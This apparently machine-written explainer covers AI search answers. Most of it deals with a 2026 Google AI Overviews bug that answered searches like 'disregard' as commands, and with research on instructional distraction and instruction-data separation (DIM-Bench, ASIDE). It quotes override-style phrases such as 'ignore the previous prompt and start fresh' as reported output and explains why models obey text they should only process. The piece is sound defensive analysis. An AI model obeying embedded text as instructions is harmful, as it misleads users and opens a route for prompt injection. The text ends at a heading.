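# When search tools treat a query as conversation with an assistant

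## What is the difference between searching for a source and asking an assistant?

A web search engine finds pages on the internet and, when someone types a few words, called a query, returns the pages most likely to match them. For most of the web's history, the results page was a ranked list of links with a short extract under each one, and people opened a link or two to get what they came for. Google, which has about 90% of the search market, now puts a summary from a language model (a program that generates text by predicting it) above the links on many results pages. In a separate conversational interface, the model's reply replaces the list.

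Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* calls the newer kind of tool an "answer engine." The main difference it describes is that people using a search engine visit the sites and put the information together themselves, while an answer engine does that for them.

Another difference is that a search engine treats a query as a description of a page, while an assistant treats it as something a person has just said to it. This hardly matters for many searches, such as looking up the boiling point of ethanol, but it matters a lot when someone wants the page itself.

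### How a search engine finds and ranks pages

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. Nobody keeps a central registry of web pages, so a program called a crawler finds them, mainly by following links from pages it already has. The crawler downloads each page's text, images and video. It also runs the page's code in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites need that code to load their text.

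Indexing software then analyses what the crawler fetched, including titles and the descriptions attached to images. It groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page from each group, and may store what it has collected in a very large database called the index, though many pages are never added.

In the serving stage, the system searches its index for pages that match the query and orders them by estimated quality and relevance. Relevance depends on hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, so a search for "bicycle repair shops" returns different pages in Paris and in Hong Kong.

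Even this older process involves some guessing about what people want. Google gives the example that "bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local results and no pictures, while "modern bicycle" is more likely to bring up pictures and no local results. A wrong guess does fairly little harm, because the output is still a set of links to other people's pages and the right one may be a little further down.

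### How a model writes a search answer

An AI answer starts from the same index. Google's guide for website owners describes a step called query fan-out, in which a model generates several related queries to run at the same time. In Google's example, for the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", the model adds searches about herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing them. The ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for the searches, and the model uses specific information from those pages to write a reply with links to pages that support it. This combination is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

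None of the three new searches, however, contains the word "fix". The expansion makes sense for someone with a weedy lawn, because it covers several things they might need to know, but it doesn't help someone trying to find an article with that exact title again. The links also serve a different purpose here. They support an answer the searcher has already read, whereas on a traditional results page they are the results.

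Google shows AI Overviews, the summaries on its results page, for only some queries. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, they are meant to get people to the gist of a complicated topic more quickly and should appear where they add some benefit. So before anyone reads a summary, a system has already classified the query as one that calls for it.

The reply's tone comes from how developers train these models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to predict how documents continue, which teaches it to write in the voices of many characters. To turn it into an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue in which the user's words fill one turn and the model writes the turn of a character called the Assistant. Post-training then adjusts the model on dialogues like this until the Assistant's replies are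 reliably helpful and accurate. According to Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) in *The Assistant Axis*, this phase may include practice on curated conversations, rewards from a second model that has learned human raters' preferences, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. The resulting helpful character is the assistant persona.

Lu and colleagues also looked for this persona inside three openly available models. They had each model play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its internal activity. In that activity, the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. The generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer were among the closest. Bounded tasks and how-to questions kept the models firmly in the Assistant character, and many search queries resemble one or the other. None of the three models was a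 search product, so the finding applies to Google's systems only by analogy. Still, if a search tool puts the query in the user's turn, as a chat assistant does, the model has been trained extensively to treat any text there as a request.

### What people want when they search

The standard way of sorting queries comes from 2002 and from Andrei Broder, a computer scientist who had worked at the search engine AltaVista. Textbooks of the time assumed that people search because they need information. Broder, in *A taxonomy of web search*, argued that this was often wrong, and divided queries by intent:

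- A navigational query aims to reach a particular site. Someone who types "haaretz" probably wants that newspaper's home page, and a list of Israeli newspapers would be a poor second best.
- An informational query aims to learn something that the searcher expects to find on one or more pages. Broder's examples run from "cars" to "normocytic anemia".
- A transactional query aims to do something on the web, such as shopping or downloading a file.

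Broder measured the shares of navigational, transactional and informational queries in two ways. From 3,190 valid responses to a 2001 pop-up survey of AltaVista users, he estimated them at 24.5%, about 36% and about 39%. He also inspected 400 queries from AltaVista's log, which gave 20%, 30% and 48%. Jansen, Booth and Spink, in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, later ran an automatic classifier over more than 1.5 million queries and classed over 80% of them as informational. It's hard to believe that searchers changed that much, and at least some of the gap probably comes from the sorting rules. Broder called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess", and the finer taxonomies researchers have built since have the same problem.

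Another category, the source-seeking query, cuts across Broder's three and is useful for comparing search engines with assistants. A source-seeking query comes from someone who wants to reach a page, document or file rather than be told what it says. Nearly all navigational queries are source-seeking, and so are many transactional ones. In Broder's survey, almost 23% of respondents said they wanted to download a file. Some informational queries are source-seeking too, such as a search for the original text of a law by someone who has to quote it. Nearly 15% of respondents wanted a site that collects links on their topic, which is very different from wanting a finished answer.

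These groups overlap, so the percentages shouldn't be added up. The figures also come from a time when anyone who wanted a fact had to open a page to get it, and some of the people who asked AltaVista for the best site on a topic would surely have taken a good paragraph instead. The survey does establish that wanting the source was common, and a search can fail someone who wants the source even when it returns a correct, well-written answer.

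### One query, three changes

Suppose someone types "consider the lobster" because they want to read David Foster Wallace's essay of that title, which *Gourmet* published in 2004. The essay is about a lobster festival in Maine and whether it is all right to boil the animals alive. Another person typing the same words might want to buy the book of the same name, and a third might want to know what Wallace argues. The query doesn't show which of these a person wants. A list of links works rather well here because it can include the magazine's page, a bookshop and an encyclopedia article.

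Now put a language model on top. Three different things can change, and people often run them together. (The replies below are made up.)

An answer can replace the source a searcher asked for. For example, someone who searches for an essay may get a results page that opens with a summary of it, as a report on a festival that turns into an argument about animal pain. Even if the summary is accurate and has links beside it, it only describes the essay the searcher wanted.

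An assistant's voice can also replace the neutral list. Here the reply begins by calling the essay a great choice, addresses the searcher as "you", and offers to suggest similar pieces, though all of the links could still be there in the same order. The list was neutral only in that it didn't talk to anyone, because a ranking is full of judgements that the searcher can't see. In Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?*, Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at UCLA, describes the workings of Google's ordinary web results as "by design, inscrutable to end users".

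Finally, the system can read a lookup as a command. "Consider" is an imperative, so a model given "consider the lobster" as the user's turn might produce some thoughts on lobsters, or ask which aspect of the lobster it should consider, without mentioning Wallace. Google's AI Overviews made this type of mistake with searches for the word "disregard". A program that only matches queries to pages can return the wrong pages, but it can't obey the query because it doesn't carry out instructions.

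These problems are worth separating because each can happen without the others, and fixing one may not fix the rest. Moving the links back to the top would help the person who wanted the essay, but neither that nor a flatter tone would stop a model from mistaking titles for instructions. If people click on fewer links when a summary appears, that is evidence about answers replacing sources, but only weak evidence about the effect of the voice.

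### From Ask Jeeves to the 2026 search box

These changes didn't arrive together. Ask Jeeves, which opened in 1997, invited people to type whole questions and showed a cartoon butler on the page. It returned mostly links, so it had the manner of an assistant but did very little answering. A few years later, Broder expected a new generation of engines to try to serve "the need behind the query", for example by responding to a search for San Francisco with hotel reservations, a map and the weather. Google's extracted snippets, from 2014, gave answers without Jeeves's assistant manner. They copied a passage from a single web page, in the original author's words, and placed it above the list of results with a link to the source.

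Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. They appeared on 6% of Google queries in January 2025 and on nearly 20% by that May, according to figures from the marketing firm Semrush reported in Communications of the ACM. Google then introduced AI Mode, the conversational interface without the list, in a post that Seobility's *Google AI Mode* dates to 5 March 2025. The worldwide expansion followed in October.

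In May 2026, Google rebuilt its search box and called the change the box's biggest upgrade in more than 25 years. The new box expands to fit long questions and accepts images, files, videos and browser tabs. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes it as "designed to anticipate your intent", with suggestions that go beyond autocomplete. Google also connected its two AI products, so a person can ask a follow-up question in an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. A search that began on an ordinary results page can now become a conversation without the person choosing a different tool. Google promised that people would still get a range of results, and gave TechRadar (2026) a similar assurance. Engadget's *Google shoves more AI into Search* noted that Google had not said whether people could turn the new features off.

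Anticipating intent also has a commercial use. Liz Reid, who runs search at Google, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public that people had begun asking longer questions in natural language. She said a conversation can show when someone has moved from researching to buying, "and so we can put better ads".

Google announced that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users a year after its debut, with queries more than doubling every quarter. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users. In July, Pichai (2026) again put AI Mode at more than one billion in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Xinhua's report on the October results, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), cites him as saying that the number of search queries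 was rising at its fastest yearly rate in five years. It also gives one billion users for the Gemini app, but that is Google's separate chatbot and shouldn't count as search.

It is less clear how well these numbers measure what people prefer. An AI Overview appears on the results page whether or not the searcher wanted one, so 2.5 billion is closer to a count of people who were shown a summary than of people who chose one. Using AI Mode was more deliberate, at least until follow-up questions began leading there.

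The length of queries is better evidence of a change in habits. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches. A longer question gives a system more information about what somebody wants. But people still type one or two words into the same box, which gives even a very good model little information.

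## Why did Google answer a search for "disregard" as if it were an order?

On 22 May 2026, many people who searched Google for "disregard" expected a definition, but the AI Overview at the top of the page showed a chatbot-style reply saying it had disregarded their message. The dictionary entry was further down.

Google's head of search later said that the system had mistaken a word to define for a command. That doesn't explain why a search engine would take commands from a query at all. The cause is probably the way language models process their input, and researchers have measured the same weakness in other settings.

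### What people saw

Google had worked as a dictionary for years. According to 9to5Google's *Google's AI Overviews break the dictionary when you use words like 'disregard'*, a search for a single word used to bring up either Google's own dictionary box or an extract from a site such as Merriam-Webster. By May, AI Overviews had largely replaced these results, so a model was now writing the definitions.

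Google's AI Overview replied to "disregard" as if it were an instruction, in wording that varied. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) records the reply "Understood. Message disregarded." The version that went viral, quoted in Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026), promised to "ignore the previous prompt and start fresh". Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026) reports "No problem at all" and an offer to answer further questions, and PhoneArena's *AI may have broken Google in the funniest way you can imagine* quotes "Message received!"

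Reporters and users soon found more words that did this, including "ignore", "dismiss", "stop", "cancel", "forget", "remember" and "start". Android Authority also found "finished", which people might say to an assistant when they are done, although it isn't a command. Futurism typed "love me" and got a declaration of love. It also lists a search for "deferent", where the AI Overview suggested that the user had confused some similar words and then defined none of them. That answer was unhelpful, but nothing in it suggests that the model treated "deferent" as an order.

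The ordinary results were still on the page, but on desktop computers a long stretch of white space in the AI Overview pushed them out of view. MacRumors saw less white space on phones. One person on MacRumors Forums (2026) had to scroll past two and a half pages to reach the first web result. As the story spread, a grid of news articles about the bug sometimes also appeared above the dictionary links, according to Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026).

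The fault didn't appear every time. The reporter at Tom's Guide never saw it on a desktop computer. On a phone, "disregard" triggered it, but "ignore" and "dismiss" didn't. One colleague had the problem on a work account but not on a personal one. Another saw it in AI Mode, which replied, "No problem. I've stopped the current action," although there was no action to stop. At Engadget, a private browser window produced the normal definition once and an AI Overview the next time, so a difference in device or account can't be the whole explanation. These reports come from a few journalists trying a few searches, so they don't show how many people ran into the bug.

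Android Authority found that the obvious fix, adding the word "definition" to the search, didn't seem to help, and 9to5Google found that it didn't always work.

Kagi, a smaller competitor to Google, immediately showed MacRumors the definition of "disregard". Microsoft's Bing also showed the definition, according to Stuff, which credits TechCrunch with the comparison. These spot checks are too limited to judge Kagi or Bing overall, but they show that a search engine could return a definition when the word was the whole query.

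### What Google said and what it fixed

Google responded that afternoon that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would come soon. Android Authority received the statement at 3:13 pm Eastern time.

The new search box was a plausible cause, because Google had announced it at its I/O conference only three days before. A Google spokesperson told MacRumors and Tom's Guide that the bug was unrelated to those announcements. Futurism reported the same week that the problem had already lasted more than a week, which would mean it began before the conference. But Futurism also said that nobody knew when the behaviour began, so its report only weakly supports Google's account.

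Liz Reid, Google's head of search, gave a fuller explanation on a podcast in June. Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, according to PPC Land's *Liz Reid says paywalls kill traffic and AI Mode favors niche publishers* (2026), and one of the added words could also be read as an order. "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition," Reid said. Her explanation fits with the denial in May, since adding words to a dictionary feature is a different project from rebuilding the search box.

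As a first fix, Google was switching off AI Overviews for terms like "disregard" by Friday afternoon in the United States, according to The Logical Indian. People who searched for the word saw news stories about the bug instead. This avoided the problem without improving how the model interpreted the word. By the time of the podcast, Google had found and fixed the bug. Reid considered it low-stakes and said that medical and financial queries get extra scrutiny before a launch. Her view of the harm seems fair, because searchers usually only had to scroll further.

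Related mistakes continued after the repair of 22 May. In mid-June, Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, described a Reddit user who had searched for "you mean a lot to me" to learn what the phrase implies and was told that "the feeling is mutual". Mehta repeated the search and got a similar result. Other affectionate phrases brought a mixture of endearments and proper explanations, and endearments were more likely for generic phrases than for specific sayings. None of these answers involved obeying an order, which suggests that the fault was broader than "action-related queries" and that the system was treating some searches as remarks addressed to it, of which commands are just the most noticeable kind.

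In October, the journalist Barry Schwartz typed a string of nonsense into Google. The AI Overview replied that "your message" might be a typo and offered to help (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*). This is a much milder case, because the model was right that the query made no sense. Still, Google could have just said that it found no matching pages, rather than answering as though somebody had written to it.

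Google has meanwhile given AI Overviews more of the page. Since November, those for definition searches have opened at full length without a click, according to Schwartz's *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* (2026). In a search for "define expandable", the AI Overview now fills the screen, and the web results start below it. If the model misread a word today, the dictionary links would be about as hard to find as they were in May, even without the white space.

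### Was the query itself the problem?

Some users on MacRumors Forums thought Google had done nothing wrong. One argued that a verb on its own is a command in English, and that a person who heard "disregard" would be unlikely to respond with a definition. Another said that people who want a definition should ask for one and "need to learn to be specific". Several pointed out that the ordinary results were still on the page, so only the white space needed fixing.

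The word "disregard" is ambiguous. Nothing in it marks it as a term to look up, and someone who typed it into a chat window would probably be giving an order.

But these people had typed "disregard" into a search engine, and others in the thread replied that a single word used to be enough there to bring up its definition. One of them added that a human who heard the word without any context would look confused. Another answered the claim that nobody responds to a word with its definition by writing "Maybe at a spelling bee". The joke is also a decent argument, because people use the setting to work out what to do with a single word, such as spelling it at a spelling bee or looking it up in a search engine.

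The advice to be specific is also unreliable, because adding "definition" sometimes failed. Only a request for the word's meaning fitted the situation, since a new search has no earlier message to disregard. A sensible listener who took the word for an order would have to ask what it referred to.

### How a search term can turn into an order

Reid explained what the system got wrong but not how it produced the error. The explanation below is an inference from how language models generally work.

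A model reads a query as part of one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a search product, the sequence would normally contain the company's instructions (to explain a word, for instance), the searcher's query, and text from any pages the system has retrieved. Labels can mark where each part begins, but they are also tokens in the sequence.

The model then turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a conventional model, as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, each token has only one embedding. "Disregard" therefore starts out as the same numbers whether it appears in the developer's instructions, a dictionary page or a search. Those numbers don't record whether the model should carry out the word or treat it as material to work on. The model has to infer that from the surrounding text, which it learns to do during training.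 Other kinds of software can separate instructions from data much more strictly, by keeping code that the computer may run and data that it may not in different regions of memory.

Post-training then biases the model toward reading a query as a message to an assistant, because it rewards helpful replies to whatever appears in the user's turn. When someone's whole chat message is "disregard", they have most likely sent something by mistake and want the assistant to forget it. In a chat, the correct reply is a short, polite acknowledgement, which is very close to what Google's searchers got.

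This tendency does no harm with most words. "Ubiquitous", for example, can't be read as an order, so a definition is almost the only reply that makes sense. But "disregard" can be a command, and if its resemblance to a chat message influences the model more than the instruction to define it, the model acknowledges the command instead. This may also be why adding "definition" was so unreliable, since "disregard definition" can itself be read as an order to disregard a definition.

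Merriam-Webster's entry for "disregard" was among the search results, and a model given its text would have had a strong hint that the user was looking up the word. Either the model never received that text or the text wasn't enough, and the news reports don't show which.

Chance can explain some of the inconsistency. Models commonly pick each next token partly at random, so if two readings are almost equally likely, the model will sometimes respond to one and sometimes to the other. Google may also have been serving different versions to different people.

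The instructions around the query probably also matter. When Mehta sent similar endearments to the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude chatbots, all three were polite but less affectionate than the AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, Reid says that Search and Gemini run on the same models. If so, the difference between Gemini's replies and the AI Overviews probably came from what Google built around the model. That is mildly encouraging, because a company can change its instructions much faster than it can train a new model.

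### How often models obey text they should process

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) named this kind of error "instructional distraction" in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*. It happens when someone gives a model a task and some text to perform it on, but the text looks like an instruction and the model follows it instead. In their main example, a researcher asks a model to translate a collection of maths problems from English into Chinese, and the model solves them instead.

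To measure it, they built DIM-Bench, a benchmark that combines four tasks (rewriting, proofreading, translation and changing the style) with five kinds of text that invite some other response. Each of the 20 combinations has 100 examples, for 2,000 in total. The prompts put the label "Instruction:" before the task and "Input:" before the text to make clear which was which.

A separate copy of GPT-4o judged each output by answering two or three yes-or-no questions about it. If the task was to translate a multiple-choice question into French, for example, the judge checked whether the output was in French, was still a multiple-choice question, and kept all the options. An output had to pass every check to count as correct.

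The researchers tested six models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The table shows how often each model did the task it had been given, averaged over the four tasks.

| Text the model had to process | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 74% | 73% | 82% |
| Requests for code | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning questions | 49% | 38% | 61% |
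| Multiple-choice questions that test for social bias | 21% | 10% | 24% |
| A passage followed by a question about it | 5% | 19% | 2% |

When asked to proofread a request for a JavaScript function, GPT-4o wrote the function instead. When asked to rewrite a question about some neighbours in a casual tone, it picked one of the answers.

The models did by far the worst on passages that ended in a question. GPT-4o handled 7 of 400 correctly, all of them translations, and the smaller Llama model handled none. GPT-4o also did much worse here than the older GPT-3.5, though it did better on maths, reasoning and bias questions. So a generally stronger model isn't necessarily better at leaving a question unanswered. More training in helpfulness may make this problem worse, but the benchmark can't show that, because the two models differ in many other ways.

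Because a score so close to zero could be the result of a faulty judge, Hwang and colleagues also compared lengths. A translated or proofread passage should be about as long as the original. The originals averaged more than 740 tokens, but most of the outputs had fewer than 200. They also read the failed outputs and found that most were attempts to answer the question.

Part of the difficulty, however, was that the passages were many times longer than the other texts, and the question came at the very end, far from the instruction. In a further test on translation, GPT-4o succeeded with 31% of passages that averaged 362 tokens and only 2% of those that averaged about 3,000. The 5% in the table therefore reflects long inputs as well as questions. But 31% is still a very poor success rate for a translation request, even though those passages were the shortest.

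Better prompts helped only a little. Hwang and colleagues tried three changes on the translation tasks, using the larger Llama model:

- They told the model outright not to solve any instruction or question in the input and to handle it as text. Success on reasoning questions rose from 70% to 75% and on maths from 92% to 96%, with no change for code or bias questions. For passages with a question it reached 13%, against a starting point that the paper gives as 9% in one place and zero in another.
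- They asked the model to reason step by step. Most scores moved by a few points at most, and the success rate for passages with a question was only 2%.
- They moved the instruction from before the text to after it. Success on requests for code fell from 82% to 8%, and maths fell to 72%.

The drop on code is the most interesting of these results. The wording of the task and the text hardly changed, but changing their order took the model from usually translating a request for code to almost never doing so. A search company that puts a query into a longer prompt also has to choose an order, and it might not notice the effect until someone searches for a word like "disregard".

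DIM-Bench applies to Google only to a limited extent. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates shouldn't be read as estimates for the models in Search today. None of the cases was a search, and the length effect can't occur with a one-word query. Still, the models often followed the text instead of the instruction, even though both were clearly labelled. A search for "disregard" gives the model much less information for telling the two apart.

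### Marking which words are instructions

If clear labels and explicit warnings aren't enough, another option is to change how the model represents its input. Zverev and colleagues did this with ASIDE (Architecturally Separated Instruction-Data Embeddings), where "data" means text that a model should process without obeying it.

They measured the result with the SEP (instruction-data separation) score, which some of the same researchers had introduced in earlier work. The test uses 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a piece of data. For each pair, the tester runs the model twice, adding a small unrelated instruction, called a probe, first to the instruction and then to the data. Suppose the task is to correct the spelling in a letter and the probe asks for the capital of France. The reply should mention Paris if the probe is among the instructions, but if the probe is a line in the letter,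 the model should correct its spelling without answering it.

A high score requires a model to answer the probe when it appears in the instructions and ignore it when it appears in the data. Requiring both is sensible, because a model that ignored every probe would look safe from distraction but be useless at following instructions. A model that answers the probe in both places hasn't separated instructions from data.

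ASIDE gives each token two possible embeddings. A token in the instructions keeps its usual one. If the same token appears in the data, ASIDE rotates its embedding by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). This makes the two versions easy to tell apart. Rotation also preserves the distances between embeddings, so words with similar embeddings stay close together. Because the rotation is fixed, the model has no extra parameters to learn.

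A developer can add this to an existing model without training it from scratch. Zverev and colleagues did this with six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, then fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and replies. For comparison, they fine-tuned standard versions of the same models in the same way. To help the standard versions distinguish instructions from data, they used special markers to show where each began and ended, and a prompt that explained which was which.

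ASIDE raised every model's SEP score, with gains ranging from 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 for Mistral 7B. On two measures of instruction-following, the models did about as well as before, except that Mistral did worse on one and slightly better on the other. An earlier method, which shifts the embeddings of data by a learned amount instead of rotating them, brought no consistent improvement.

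The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity. With ASIDE, the classifier was perfectly accurate from the start of processing, while with the standard model it became reliable only after several layers. They then found a pattern of activity that corresponds to "this is an instruction". In the standard model, 39% of the tokens in probes hidden among the data activated this pattern, compared with 15% with ASIDE.

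Another experiment makes it fairly clear that the rotation itself was responsible. When the researchers gave the hidden probes ordinary instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the ASIDE model carried out the probes almost twice as often.

This is good evidence that part of the problem lies in how models represent text, and that it is partly fixable there. The fix is incomplete, since some hidden probes still register as instructions. The models tested are also small compared with those large companies offer.

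Search also poses a more basic difficulty, because ASIDE needs to know in advance which tokens are instructions and which are data. This is simple for the contents of emails in an email program and the web pages that a search engine retrieves, which are always data. Zverev and colleagues leave aside general-purpose chatbots, where the system would have to work out the role of each piece of text as it arrives.

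Google's search box now has the same problem. If Google marked every query as data, it would define "disregard" but no longer treat "plan a weekend in Lisbon" as a request. If it marked every query as an instruction, it would treat "disregard" as an order again. For a technique like ASIDE to help with the query itself, Google would first need another way to tell whether the person was looking up a word or making a request.

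## How does a search system decide what a query is asking for, and how often is it wrong?

A search system has to estimate what someone wants using the query and any other information it has about the search. This estimate affects whether the person gets a list of links, a written answer or an invitation to chat. Outside researchers can count how often each of these appears, but it's much harder to find out how often each was the wrong response, because only the searcher knows what they wanted.

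### What a system can learn from a query

A query's words are the most direct evidence. "Why" at the start usually means someone wants an explanation, while the name of a newspaper usually means they want its site. A longer query generally gives the system more evidence. These signals can mislead. "Where the wild things are" is five words long and starts with a question word, but most people who type it are probably looking for the picture book.

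Context can settle some of these cases. "Consider the lobster" is easier to interpret if the same person has just searched for David Foster Wallace, and earlier messages in a chat can help in the same way.

Clicks are another signal of what a searcher wants. In *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For*, Yu and Limock (2022) trained a classifier on how people behaved during a search. It correctly sorted 69% of real searches into Broder's navigational, informational and transactional types. A current model would probably do better, but Google has to decide whether to show a summary before the person has clicked on anything. It could use clicks from earlier searches for the same words, but those show the most common intent, which may not be this person's. Summaries also make clicks harder to interpret, because someone who reads one and opens no link may have found what they wanted or given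 up.

With signals like these, Google has to decide whether to generate an answer and whether to open a conversation.

Google has described its policy on AI answers only broadly. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google requires "high confidence" in the quality of AI Overviews and some added benefit. Google holds them back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but it doesn't publish the thresholds. A summary of Wallace's essay could meet all these conditions even when the searcher wanted the essay itself.

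A search system can let the user decide when to start a conversation. Google's help page lists three ways to open AI Mode: going to its web address, tapping AI Mode after typing a question, and tapping it in the Google app. Anyone who does one of these has chosen to chat, so the system doesn't have to guess that from the query.

### Which queries get an AI Overview

Because Google keeps its thresholds private, Xu and colleagues measured its search results instead. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the queries that Google listed as trending in the United States in each of 19 topic categories. An automated browser then typed each query into Google and recorded whether an AI Overview appeared. The browser ran on servers in Virginia and started with an empty profile each time, so earlier searches couldn't affect the results.

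Of the 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with one of 15 question words and 9.5% for the rest. Queries that began with "how" (84.3%) or "why" (73.4%) produced AI Overviews more often than those that began with "who" (47.9%) or "did" (39.8%).

Longer queries were generally more likely to get an AI Overview, even without a question word. AI Overviews appeared for 38.7% of non-questions with six or more words. The rate didn't rise steadily with length, though, as it was 9.9% for single words and only 3.4% for two-word queries. Perhaps more of the single words were searches for a definition and more of the pairs were people's names, but that is a guess.

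The rate also varied by topic, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion (based on only 142 queries) to 39.9% for science and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. It was 7.5% for politics, where Google seems to be cautious, but 26.6% for health, which is also a sensitive subject. The health rate was nearly twice the average.

Questions made up less than 8% of the sample, and nearly two-thirds of the AI Overviews (4,867 of 7,583) appeared on queries that weren't questions by this rule. The wording of those queries usually makes it less clear whether the person wanted an answer.

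The 13.7% is the share of trending queries that got an AI Overview, not of all Google searches. Trending queries over-represent topics in the news, and just over half of these were about sport. Leaving sport out raises the rate to about 18%. The comparisons between kinds of query are more useful than the overall rate, although they too come from one country and from browsers with no search history.

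The bigger limitation for judging mistakes is that the crawler recorded whether an AI Overview appeared, but not whether anyone wanted it. "Where" was the most common question word, with 1,092 queries, and 65.5% of them got an AI Overview. Someone who types "where to watch" and the name of a match might want the name of the channel or a link to the broadcast.

A study of Spanish news sites comes a little closer to measuring how often search systems misjudge a query. Clara Soteras, who co-wrote it, reports in Search Engine Journal's *How AI Is Reshaping Search Intent* that AI Overviews appeared on 38.9% of brand-related queries for the news outlet 20 Minutos and 11.1% of those for its competitor El Español. She also points out that people who search for a brand already intend to visit its site. If so, many of these summaries appeared above the link the person wanted. Soteras considers this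 good for the outlet, because a citation there marks it as an authority, but a reader who wants the home page has more to scroll past. These percentages aren't error rates, because a brand-related query may combine the outlet's name with a topic, and a summary might help with some of those.

### Do researchers' categories include wanting a source?

Researchers need a category for source-seeking queries before they can count how many a system misjudges, and two of the largest recent classification schemes don't have one.

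In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations on a website where people typed a prompt, saw replies from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. They sorted the prompts into factual lookup, information synthesis, analysis, recommendation, explanation, guidance, creative generation, text processing and "other". Only 19.3% were factual lookup, which is good evidence that people ask these systems for much more than facts. But none of the nine categories is for reaching a page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reprints the definitions, which describe factual lookup as retrieving "a precise, objective fact or specific information". They also cover prompts that are malformed or have no meaningful intent, and "consider the lobster" might well be classed as one.

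In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled queries from real chats with language models as information seeking, content creation, coding, not English or no request. Their guidelines count anything that resembles a search engine's keyword query as information seeking. They then divided 3,077 information-seeking queries into factoid ones, which a single verifiable source can answer, and analytical ones, which need reasoning or judgement. So if someone typed a report's title to download it, the scheme would label the query as information seeking and could then only classify it as factoid or analytical.

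These gaps are understandable because both datasets come from chats, and people seldom use a chatbot to reach a website. Lichtenegger, Urman and Hannák (2025), in *Rethinking Search Intent*, asked 82 people to look back at their last three sessions with a search engine and their last three with a chatbot. Navigational queries were nearly absent from the chatbot sessions. Categories that suit a chat cause problems when a company applies them to a search box.

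Google's account of AI Mode shows how a search system could miss that a query is asking for a page. *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S* groups the uses under five verbs: explore, decide, learn, create and do. None of them covers reaching a page, though the document has plenty of signs that people want to. "Find" heads its list of top keywords. Queries that begin with "where to" or "where should I" are often about finding product information or manuals, filing a form or streaming live sport. One sample query asks for a list of websites with Python training videos, and Google files it under technology and coding, although it is a request for sources phrased as a chat message.

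Lichtenegger and colleagues divide searches into knowledge-oriented (facts, news and general information), solution-oriented (advice and recommendations) and resource-oriented (specific websites, tools, services or actions). The resource-oriented category fits someone looking for an essay, but it merges Broder's navigational and transactional queries, so it also includes someone who wants a restaurant booked. An assistant might make the booking, but it can't replace the essay. The *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) is more specific and includes "refinding request" and "unknown-item search" among its types of retrieval. *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026), which draws on interviews, links the way people phrase a request to the type of answer they expect, a link that a search system has to guess.

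### How well do the labels agree?

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two people who label the same items, corrects for agreement expected by chance. If *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two WILDSEEK annotators averaged 0.80 over four rounds of sorting queries into the five intents. If chance would have produced 30% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.80 would mean they agreed on 86% of queries.

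Miroyan and colleagues report a similar figure, 0.812, but it measures how well GPT-4.1's labels match human ones on 150 prompts, not how well people agree with each other. Lichtenegger and colleagues give no agreement figure with their preliminary findings.

A kappa of 0.80 is high, but broad categories make it easier to reach because most people can tell a request for code from a request for a poem. *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017) describes an earlier study in which Russell and colleagues had people label search sessions under a finer scheme and struggled to get enough agreement on the ambiguous ones. A system is also most likely to get those searches wrong.

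Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they label "consider the lobster" as a request for information when the person wanted the essay. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that only the original user "knows the hidden intent behind their prompt". To check that users weren't voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 samples. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste, but the result suggests that outsiders are a fairly poor substitute for the person who asked.

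Neither Xu and colleagues nor any of these taxonomy studies measured how often a deployed search engine misjudges a query. A researcher could measure this by asking people what they wanted, as Lichtenegger and colleagues did, and recording what Google showed them, as Xu and colleagues did.

### When a chatbot answers without looking

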